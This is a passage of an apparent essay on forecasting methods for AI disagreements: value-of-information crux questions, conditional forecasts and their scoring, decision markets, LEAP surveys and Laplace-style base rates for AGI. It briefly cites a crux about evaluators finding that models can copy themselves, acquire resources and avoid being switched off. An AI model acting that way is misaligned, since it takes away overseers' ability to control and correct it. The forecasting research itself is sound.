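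The interviews yielded 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers then selected a smaller set for longer study, at around 20 minutes per question. They compared 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070 the ratio was eleven, but that difference could more easily be chance (p = .10).

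The ninefold advantage over the platform questions is less impressive because those questions were so uninformative. On average, each of the seven interview questions due by 2030 would remove about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty. The highest-scoring of them, on the administrative warning shot, averaged 3.6%, but most of that came from one superforecaster. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Scenarios in which the event happened therefore made up half of their probability of extinction, which gave the question a score of 25% for this person. Without that answer, the question's average would have been about 0.5%.

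The comparison also favoured the interviews, because the researchers had chosen most of the 13 interview questions for their high ratings in earlier quick rounds, whereas the ten platform questions were just popular with users. A fairer test would have drawn the interview questions at random from the 75. As a check, the researchers picked two at random from those rated poorly. One of these, about AI buying goods and services on its own, scored almost nothing with the superforecasters, but the experts ranked it second among the questions due by 2030. The quick rounds may therefore have discarded questions that experts would have found useful.

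All eight superforecasters thought extinction from AI very unlikely, at 0.25% on average, and only four to six experts answered each question. VOI also measures how much people *expect* to change their minds. The first answers are due in 2030, so nobody can yet check whether these forecasters will react as they said. The study is therefore decent evidence that interviews produce better questions than choosing popular ones does, though the figure of nine could easily change with a different eight people. The study also took a lot of work, and the researchers recommend shorter interviews with only one or two questions from each.

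### Eight weeks of disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration between two groups. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting a million years) by 2100. Eleven "concerned" participants, many of them AI safety researchers, thought it quite likely. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, where each person had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes together.

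The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the arguments. Six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each group described its opponents' best arguments much as the opponents did. This is an easier test than Caplan's, since no judge had to tell real believers from impostors, but it suggests that the two groups had listened to each other.

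The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent around ten minutes on each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four. The best question that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the answer will close about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

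### Questions that bring two people closer

The 5% comes from a measure called *value of discrimination* (VOD), which is how much two people's disagreement about U should shrink once they know the answer to Q. If D is their disagreement, then

VOD = D(now) − [p × D(if Q) + (1 − p) × D(if not Q)]

D is the sum of what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. The two people usually disagree about Q as well, so p is a compromise between their probabilities, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. They should end up closer together if VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative.

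The researchers illustrate this with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The compromise probability is 22%, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. On the logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more, because Yael will be far more worried and Blake hardly more worried at all. Their views will move closer only if METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

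However, Yael doesn't expect their own forecast to fall. By Yael's numbers, the average forecast after METR's verdict is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, the same as Yael's current forecast. The two must match for anyone whose probabilities are consistent, because a person who expected their forecast to fall should lower it now. The expected convergence comes entirely from the compromise probability, which gives some weight to Blake's view that METR will probably find nothing.

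It follows that if two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect its outcome to bring them closer together. The two camps therefore need questions on which their forecasts differ, and it helps if they agree about what each answer would mean. The household robot question does well on both counts. Ana, the forecaster from the earlier example, gives the robot a 41% chance of arriving and LeCun a 30% chance of being right, while Ben gives them 62% and 20%. They are now 10 points apart on LeCun, but they will be 5 points apart if the robot arrives and 4 if it doesn't.

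### Borrowing the other side's probability

The Forecasting Research Institute says in its project summary that it is exploring "counterpart credences", which would measure how far one side should expect to move if the other side is right about how likely a crux is. For instance, if Blake's 15% is correct, Yael's expected forecast after METR's verdict is 0.15 × 30.5% + 0.85 × 19.4%, or about 21.1%, instead of 22.9%.

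The full report already does part of this without using the name. An appendix recalculates each group's VOI using its own updates but the other group's probabilities for the cruxes. Under their own probabilities, the sceptics expected to learn little from METR's verdict, because the median sceptic gave the dangerous abilities only a 1% chance of being found. Under the concerned group's probabilities, the question's median VOI for sceptics was about 120 times as high, and the question rose from eighth place to second. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that such differences are opportunities to bet, since each group expects the other to be more surprised than that other group itself expects to be.

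Counterpart credences suit the dispute over LLMs well because people who can't agree on whether LeCun is right can still exchange forecasts for robots. If Ana's 41% forecast for the robot is right, Ben's credence that LeCun is right should rise on average from 20% to about 26%. If Ben's 62% forecast is right, Ana's credence in LeCun should fall on average from 30% to about 25%.

### Why one answer settles so little

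The institute argues that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find a single question that would bring them much closer, because "If such a question existed, they would already disagree less." This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't strictly follow. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves imagine Alice, who puts extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether AI will transform growth by then, and they can both know this and still disagree just as much until 2030.

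Real disputes are seldom this simple. The only top cruxes the two groups shared were about whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants also wanted to know about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. One of the concerned group's best questions was whether well-known safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The answer had no value to the median sceptic, and the researchers who ran the study expected it to push the two sides about 10% further apart.

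Very low probabilities also limit how much anyone can expect to learn. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of one day putting it at 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% probability already accounts for the full 0.1%. Questions that resolve by 2030 may also provide little evidence about what will happen by 2100.

Several answers together can shift a forecast more than one can. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of yes and no answers to four high-scoring questions. The group's probability of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its original level if all four bad events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. Ben could combine milestones in the same way. Suppose he had three, each with the same probabilities as the robot milestone. One failure would raise LeCun's chance of being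 right from 20% to 37%, and three would raise it to 76%, provided the milestones were independent of each other both if LeCun is right and if he is wrong. But if all three needed the same delicate robot hand and nobody could build it, the second and third failures would barely raise that chance further.

Conditional forecasts are also unstable. The concerned group estimated the probability of existential catastrophe if AI killed growing numbers of people in a series of incidents. The median forecast was 37% when participants spent ten minutes on the question. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, below the group's starting point of 25%. Such incidents would show that AI is dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute mentions this second effect in a comment on the conditional trees study, while explaining why a different kind of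 warning shot, without deaths, had made experts more worried. Anyone who collects conditional forecasts about LLMs should therefore ask forecasters for their reasons, and ask again after they have had time to think.

### From extinction to capability

Both studies were about catastrophe rather than AI capability, which is a serious objection to borrowing their numbers here. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration hardly disagreed about long-run capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed about what would happen next, which depends on governments and on the goals AI systems develop, as well as on what those systems can do.

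The low scores of capability questions in these studies are therefore weak evidence of their value for judging LeCun's view. Learning that AI can write software may not change anybody's forecast of extinction, but it could still be informative about LLMs. A dispute about capability should also be easier to test, because the milestones are closer to the claim itself and a forecaster who gives LeCun a 20% or 30% chance of being right has much more room to revise that forecast than one who puts extinction at 0.1%. The best question about LLMs might therefore close more than 5% of the gap.

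Some of the forecasts bear on LeCun's argument. For a robotics milestone by 2030, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 5%. The groups were close on coding, at 65% and 70%, and the sceptics were more optimistic about solving new mathematical problems, at 20% compared with 10%. So these sceptics, like LeCun, doubted robots more than software or mathematics. The robotics question was also one of the better ones for bringing the groups together, with a median VOD of 2.8% of the maximum, while the coding and mathematics questions had negative scores. These were ten-minute forecasts by 22 people in 2023, so they are only a hint about where to look. In later interviews, two sceptics said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data much as people do, which is what LeCun is trying to achieve.

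Neuroscience has a closer precedent for a contest between research programmes. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two theories of consciousness. Supporters of both had helped write down in advance what each theory predicted about brain activity. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex, and global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when an image disappeared. The researchers found neither as predicted. Both camps kept their theories, but each learned which of its predictions had failed. The household robot test could also be designed to show which predictions fail. A robot that plans the washing-up correctly and then drops the wet plate would support LeCun's explanation much more than one that can't work out what to wash first.

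## Scoring a forecast whose condition may never be settled

By January 2031 a judge will be able to tell whether a robot has done eight of the ten chores. It may still be unclear whether LeCun was right, because LLMs could be short of human-level intelligence then but reach it in 2034. Ana gives the robot a 20% chance if he is right and 50% if he is wrong, so somebody has to decide which forecast to score.

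The usual rule is to score P(M | C) if C happens and otherwise to void it, as though nobody had asked.

### Why voiding keeps forecasters honest

Let S(p, M) be any proper score for a forecast p of the milestone, counted so that higher is better. A forecaster receives S if C happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the expected score is

P(C) × E[S(p, M) | C] + P(not C) × 0

where E[S(p, M) | C] is the average score the forecaster expects in the cases where C happens. The choice of p doesn't affect P(C), so that factor shrinks the expected score in the same proportion for every p. Since S is proper, the best p is still P(M | C). The argument requires P(C) to be above zero and the forecast to have no influence on C.

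With the log score, voiding follows from scoring C and M together. A joint forecast gives probabilities to three outcomes: C with M, C without M, and no C. If C and M both happen, the score is

ln P(C and M) = ln P(C) + ln P(M | C)

For Ana that is ln 0.06 = ln 0.3 + ln 0.2, or −2.81 = −1.20 − 1.61. If C fails, she scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, for her forecast of C, and her forecast of M given C is not scored. The split separates her skill at judging research programmes from her skill at judging robots, which the Brier score doesn't do as cleanly.

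Scorers can safely void a forecast when its condition fails, but not when the milestone fails to occur. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 finding by Lerch and colleagues that forecasters gain by exaggerating the chance of an extreme event if they are scored only when it happens. If journalists looked back at robot forecasts only after a robot had succeeded, the best forecast would always be 100%. A badly chosen condition can have a similar effect. Suppose people will concede that LeCun was right only once a robot with a world model works in ordinary kitchens. Nearly every case in which C counts as true will then include the robot, and an honest forecaster will put P(M | C) near 100%. The scoring is still proper, but the forecast is now conditional on people conceding that LeCun was right rather than on his being right.

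### What voiding costs

If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, a hundred questions yield about ten scores, because the rest are void. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, point out that it takes many outcomes to tell a well-calibrated forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. If the true probability is 70%, the first forecast beats the second by an average of 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022, in log score per question. At that rate, it takes about 140 scored questions for the evidence to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1, which means writing about 1,400 questions if nine in ten are void.

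Those figures assume that every question has its own condition. In the dispute over LLMs, all the questions share one condition, so a hundred milestone forecasts conditional on LeCun being right will produce either a hundred scores or none.

Prediction markets void a bet by refunding it, a mechanism Dynomight describes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. A trader might pay 20 cents for a contract on the robot arriving, conditional on LeCun being right. If he is wrong, the trader gets the 20 cents back. If he is right, the contract pays $1 when the robot arrives and nothing if it doesn't. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, gets the same price without refunds by selling contracts on combinations of events. Dividing the price of "LeCun is right and the robot arrives" by the price of "LeCun is right" gives the conditional probability.

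A conditional bet ties up a trader's money even if it is later refunded. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* notes that a trader who could earn 4% in a savings account has little reason to correct a conditional price when the bet may be refunded. Over four years, 20 cents in that account would earn about 3.4 cents. A trader who thinks the robot's true chance is 25% expects to gain 5 cents if the bet stands, but only 1.5 cents overall, because it stands only 30% of the time. The price would have to be about 11 points too low for the trade to match the savings account. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives weak customer demand and the nuisance of refunds as reasons why markets have been slow to offer conditional questions.

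Platforms also annul questions that turn out to be flawed. Bosse and colleagues report that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, and they estimate a rate of about 4% for the questions their own automated system writes. In a conditional question, both the condition and the outcome can be ambiguous, and "LeCun is right" is much vaguer than most Metaculus questions.

### When the forecast helps to decide the condition

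The proof that voiding is safe fails if the forecaster can influence C, as forecasters in a *decision market* are meant to do. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes how such a market combines a conditional market for each possible action with a rule that picks an action based on the resulting forecasts. The simplest rule, MAX, picks the action with the highest forecast chance of success.

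Suppose that a government will fund whichever of two robot programmes an expert rates more likely to succeed, and will pay the expert more for a lower Brier score on the forecast for that programme. The expert believes that the LLM programme has a 50% chance of success and the world-model programme 10%. An honest expert gets the LLM programme funded and expects a Brier score of 0.25. If the expert instead says 5% for the LLM programme, the government funds the world-model programme, and the honest 10% forecast for that one has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The false 5% forecast is never scored, so the expert expects to earn more by steering the government away from the programme the expert thinks is more likely to succeed.

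Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that under the MAX rule, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains, no scoring rule that treats the actions alike reliably leads the decision maker to the best one. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making*, analyse a remedy in which every action has some chance of being selected. If the government funds a programme with probability φ and divides the expert's score, S, by φ, the expected payment for that forecast is φ × S/φ = S, whatever φ is, so the expert no longer gains by steering the choice. But a programme with a 1% chance of selection would have its score multiplied by 100, and the government would sometimes have to fund the programme it thinks is worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) raises both objections and proposes paying experts for forecasts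 of some observable stand-in for the results, so that their pay doesn't depend on the decision.

*Joint Scoring Rules* offers another solution when there are two or more experts. The decision maker pays each expert only for outscoring the others. An expert gains nothing by steering the government towards an easily predicted programme, because that makes the task easier for the rivals too.

### A conditional forecast is not a causal one

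Even when forecasters have no influence over C, P(M | C) doesn't measure what C would bring about. In the earlier example of labs that switch to world models, a switch was good news, because it suggested that the labs had seen promising results. It could equally be bad news. Suppose that labs switch mainly when LLM-controlled robots disappoint them:

| | Probability | Chance that labs switch | Robot if they switch | Robot if they don't |
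|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM robots stall | 50% | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| LLM robots keep improving | 50% | 10% | 70% | 60% |

Switching adds ten percentage points in both rows. If a government made the labs switch, the robot's chance would be 50%, the average of 30% and 70%. If it stopped them from switching, the chance would be 40%. Statisticians write the 50% figure as P(M | do(A)), where A is the switch.

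A forecaster who learns only that the labs have switched should conclude that LLM robots have probably stalled, since 89% of switches (0.40/0.45) happen in that case. P(M | A) is therefore 0.89 × 30% + 0.11 × 70%, or about 34%. If the labs don't switch, the same reasoning gives 53%. Someone who used these two figures to decide whether to switch would think that switching lowers the probability of M by 18 points, when it raises it by ten.

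This problem is central to a dispute about *futarchy*, Hanson's proposal that voters should choose goals and conditional markets should determine policies. Dynomight argues that such markets reveal correlations and can't guide decisions by themselves. For example, a falling share price might lead Tesla's board to fire Elon Musk, so the price would be lower in the cases where he is fired even if firing him didn't lower it.

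The difficulty remains when the market itself makes the decision. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and otherwise always lands tails. The coin with the higher market price gets flipped, and traders in the other market get refunds. A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran this as a real market and said he would reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. Traders bid coin B up to about 90%, far above coin A, the better coin. They could hardly lose by buying B at any price under $1. If it proved to be the heads coin, the market would flip it and pay them $1, and if it proved to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back.

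In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that these prices are badly biased but says this is because new information comes out after traders set a price and before somebody decides. The prices in Bailey's market did become accurate by the close. Dynomight replied with a version that might close on any day, so the bias can last until the end. Hanson's answer is to run a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options, and to let people with inside knowledge of the decision trade. His *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Overcoming Bias, suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would have adopted. A reader objected that the prices would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, which seems correct.

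Dynomight is right about what a conditional price means, and gives a short proof that no payout formula can fix the problem. Two traders may agree about every case in which the bets stand and disagree only about the cases that end in refunds. Both then expect the same money from any contract, so no contract can reveal their disagreement. Hanson's precautions could still work for a company board that decides on an announced day. But labs shift their research gradually, over years and based on private results, which makes the sequence Hanson warns against hard to avoid. A forecast of the robot "if the labs adopt world models" is therefore poor evidence about what adoption would achieve.

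The problem hardly arises for "if LeCun is right", because no lab controls whether he is right. It does arise if a judge replaces the claim with an event that somebody controls, such as AMI entering a benchmark contest.

### When no event settles the question

If nobody ever establishes whether the condition C was true, every forecast is void, and a forecaster who said 1% does as well as one who said 99%.

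A judge can substitute a checkable *proxy condition*, such as that no LLM has passed some broad test of human-level work by the end of 2030. Ana thinks this is 95% likely if LeCun is right and 40% likely if he is wrong, since LLMs might just be late. The proxy then has a 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40%, or 56.5%, chance of being met, and LeCun is right in only about half of those cases. If the test result bears on robots only through whether LeCun is right, her forecast conditional on the proxy is about 35%, the average of 20% and 50%. That correctly answers the question the judge wrote, but it differs by 15 points from her forecast conditional on LeCun being right.

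A panel's vote can also serve as the proxy. LEAP settles its AGI question this way, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes. Panelists estimate the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's own members will agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance, and a median date of 2050 if it happens. Because the date assumes that it happens, someone who gave exactly those two answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%.

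The definition leaves less room to argue about what qualifies as AGI, and a judge can count the votes. But the definition excludes physical work, so a majority could declare that AGI exists before any robot can be trusted with a simple task such as handling a wet plate. The vote also wouldn't establish whether the system was an LLM, so LeCun's claim would need a separate question.

An error over another LEAP question shows how easily a forecast of a vote gets mistaken for a forecast of the world. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that each best matched reality. The institute's report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits Yarrow Bouchard with noticing the mistake and works through its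 effect. Take an expert who does give rapid progress a 23% chance. This expert also thinks the panel will pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and with 20% probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel picks it is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The survey instead asked for a share of the votes. If a forecaster gives a rapid world a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to vote "rapid" in that world and 20% in any other, the best answer under a squared-error score is the probability-weighted average, 36%. Under an absolute-error score it is 20%, the more probable of the two shares. The same belief can therefore appear in the results as 20%, 23% or 36%.

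A superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and titotal reasonably doubts that he was the only one. The institute corrected its wording, so the 23% now refers to panelists. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended the design, arguing that no one can check the panel's accuracy unless the question has an observable answer. He also said the error didn't affect the report's main findings. Both points seem fair, but we still don't know what the respondents believed. titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, and then separately how the panel will vote.

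Voters can also choose only among the options they are given. Even LEAP's *slow* scenario had robots loading dishwashers in some modern homes, with occasional human guidance. If LeCun is right and his alternative arrives late, progress may be slower than that, and the panel would have no way to say so.

*Reciprocal scoring*, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed in 2021 for questions that can never be resolved, doesn't require a judge. Two groups consider the same question separately, and each forecaster is scored on how closely they predict the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to be careful and well informed, an honest estimate is also the best guess at that median.

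Rival camps don't expect this of each other. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) considers a related device, a prediction market that settles without an outside outcome, and concludes that traders will be truthful only if they have a common prior, meaning that they would agree if they had the same information. Ana and Ben might not have one. If Ben's score depended on a group of LeCun's colleagues, he would do best to state their forecast instead of his own. This could show whether he understands them, as Caplan's test does, but not who was right about LLMs.

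### Scoring the views instead of the condition

A better method, where there are enough milestones, is to let each side forecast them from its own premise and add up the scores. The milestones resolve whether or not anybody settles C. For each one, take the log score of LeCun's side minus the log score of the side that trusts LLMs. The total is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between the two views, provided the milestones are independent under each view. In this example all the figures, including the outcomes, are invented:

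| Milestone by the end of 2030 | Chance if LeCun is right | Chance if he is wrong | Outcome | Difference in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves another famous conjecture | 95% | 95% | yes | 0 |
| An LLM agent runs a small online shop for six months | 40% | 80% | yes | −0.69 |
| An LLM predicts what happens next in everyday videos as well as a ten-year-old | 20% | 60% | no | +0.69 |
| A robot loads a dishwasher in an unfamiliar home | 30% | 60% | no | +0.56 |
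| A robot folds laundry in an unfamiliar home | 30% | 60% | no | +0.56 |

The differences add up to 1.12, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 3.1 in LeCun's favour. That would raise Ana's probability that he is right from 30% to 57%.

That is too much if both robots failed for the same reason, the lack of a delicate hand. Once the dishwasher robot had failed, LeCun's side might have put the chance of the laundry robot failing at 95%, and the other side at 90%. The second failure then adds only ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.05, instead of 0.56. The Bayes factor falls to about 1.8, and Ana's probability rises only to 44%. When results arrive at different times, both sides can avoid double counting by revising their remaining forecasts after each one. For milestones due on the same day, they would have to forecast each combination of results. Choosing milestones that have little in common is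 easier, and Bosse and colleagues want diverse question sets for the same reason.

Each side has to supply its own numbers. If Ben wrote the forecasts for LeCun's side, he could discredit it with foolish ones, and voiding wouldn't stop him, because these milestones count whether or not C is true. Someone who is certain that LeCun is right does best by stating P(M | C) honestly, but someone who is only 80% sure would be tempted to hedge by giving the dishwasher robot 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36% instead of 30%.

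The total also reflects the skill of the people who wrote the forecasts. LeCun's colleagues could lose points because they were too optimistic about their own robots, even if he is right about LLMs. It would help to have several forecasters write each column and to add a third column for systems that combine an LLM with a world model. Even then, the total shows only which of the listed views led to better forecasts, and all of the forecasts may have been bad.

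### How well AI systems make conditional forecasts

According to Alexander, specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions, and could answer hundreds of conditional ones with no bets to refund. Several companies already sell this. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions, about a year before November 2026, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. Alexander heard this from people at the institute and gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unclear. Those people expected gradual improvement, thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and planned to have a better measure within a few months.

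The institute has also begun testing models on replayed strategy games, where the true conditional probability is known. Lee and colleagues ran eight games of FreeCiv, an open-source relative of *Civilization*, up to turn 60, then replayed each game from that point 1,000 times with different random numbers. The true P(Y | X) is the share of replays with X in which Y also happens. Each of 24 language models forecast Y from a report on turn 60, then forecast it again after being told that X would happen.

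When X should have moved the forecast by more than five points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move it, and on average the second forecast was no better than the first. The average squared distance from the true probability was 0.119, or a typical error of about 34 percentage points. A simple base rate from the other games, which ignored X, scored 0.064, and no model beat it.

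Most of the models' error came from misjudging the game, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears that models are bad at conditionals. A forecaster who knew the true P(Y) and ignored X would have scored 0.015, and none of the models beat the base rate on the ordinary mid-range questions about FreeCiv either. They also had an incomplete report and, wherever the researchers could control it, little time to reason. The finding about the size of updates is more useful for forecasting AI milestones, since a model may correctly judge that the robot is less likely if LeCun is right but badly misjudge how much less likely.

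Models did better on a causal question with a familiar mechanism. In a simulated epidemic, Lee and colleagues asked how many people would catch the disease after a vaccination campaign, and all 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Textbooks give equations for how an epidemic spreads, but not for how a stall in LLMs would affect household robots.

Language models' probabilities can also contradict one another. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for probabilities of events in stock-return data, then calculated how much a bettor could win for certain by exploiting the contradictions. Irrelevant details could increase the incoherence tenfold. The guaranteed winnings were also larger when the events had richer logical connections, and conditional forecasts depend on such connections. FutureSearch says in *Forecast Conditional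 Scenarios* that its tool forecasts the outcome with and without the condition in a single run to keep the two forecasts consistent. Users of other systems can ask for P(C), P(M) and both conditional forecasts, then check them against the law of total probability, as Ben did.

AI systems might also help with causal questions by forecasting every combination of the factors that could mislead. In the example of the switching labs, a system would estimate the robot's chance separately for the cases where LLM robots stall and where they improve, then give each case its original 50% weight. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

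## Base rates for milestones and for changes of approach

Supposing that LeCun is right, Ana gave the household robot a 20% chance. She based this on three invented numbers: a 40% chance that his alternative matures in time, a 35% chance of the robot if it does, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Two base rates can replace some of this guesswork with evidence: how often milestones of this kind arrive by a given date, and how often an out-of-favour approach overtakes the dominant one.

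### Starting from a record of failure

If no robot has ever passed the household test, the observed success rate is zero, but that doesn't mean next year's chance is zero too. Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the opposite case in the eighteenth century. If someone has watched for three days and seen the sun rise each time, the observed rate is 100%, but three sunrises hardly justify certainty about a fourth.

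Laplace assumed that each trial has the same unknown probability of success, p, and that beforehand every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures in a row, each value of p keeps a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the chance of failing n times if p is correct. The average value of p is then

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

This is *Laplace's rule of succession* applied to a run of failures. The forecaster acts as though they had seen one success and one failure before the real trials began.

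*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Davidson counted from the founding of the field in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. That makes the chance of failing again 65/66 in the next year, 66/67 in the year after, and so on. Multiplying these over 16 years gives about an 80% chance of continued failure, and so about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

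Davidson then rejected this answer because the same rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The rule's results also depend on an arbitrary unit of time. The 91% assumes one-year trials, and it becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

To fix this, he chooses the *first-trial probability*, 1/k, from what is known about similar projects, and calls the result a *semi-informative prior*. A second number, the count of "virtual successes", sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty failures lower it to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, to 1/150 with one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson thinks the estimate falls too much with 0.1 virtual successes and too little with ten, and he mostly uses one.

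With that choice, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(k + n), and Laplace's rule is the special case k = 2. The chance of failing for m more years is

(k+n−1)/(k+n) × (k+n)/(k+n+1) × … × (k+n+m−2)/(k+n+m−1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (k + n − 1)/(k + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central choice for AGI was k = 300. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 years of failure, so the chance of AGI in the four years to the end of 2030 is 1 − 369/373, or about 1%.

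| First-trial probability | AGI by the end of 2030, counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 5.3% | 12.9% |
| 1/50 | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 1/100 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 1/300 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Davidson includes 2000 as a starting date because computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable around then. The starting date matters little when k is large, because someone who expected a project to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure.

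### Where the first-trial probability comes from

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/k means an even chance of success within the first k − 1 years. Davidson chose k = 300 by comparing four reference classes. That value implies an even chance, as of 1956, that AGI would take more than 299 years.

He gives the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he uses 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. The rarity of technologies that transformed work and society suggests a figure below 1/130. He also suggests a ceiling of about 1/100, because a higher figure would predict implausibly many inventions if he applied it to everything scientists were trying to build in 2020. The best data come from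 notable mathematical conjectures, which people have solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, but he thinks they are the least relevant to AGI.

The conjectures show how quickly a base rate can go out of date. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. A forecast for mathematics in 2030 that still used the rate of 1 in 170 would rely on data from a period when only people did the work.

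Treating each year as one trial may also be wrong, since far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. The first definition raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, and the second raised it to 15%, because both inputs were growing so fast that the next few years would contain many trials. His final weighted average was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

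These numbers leave out almost everything known about AI. The calculation uses the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet, but not how close today's systems are to it. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. By late 2026 it probably makes them too low. His estimates are a reasonable starting point, but a forecaster who used nothing else would give the same answer whether LLMs could prove theorems or still struggled with arithmetic.

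A narrower milestone needs its own k. Suppose a forecaster dates serious work on the household robot from 2015 and thinks it would have been fair then to give it an even chance of success within 20 years. Then k is 21, n is 11, and the chance by the end of 2030 is 4/35, or about 11%. Using the AGI value of k = 300 would have given 1.3%. Ana's 10% for the robot if no alternative matures is close to the 11%, but another forecaster could easily choose a different start date or a different period for the even chance, which would change the result.

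### Following a trend

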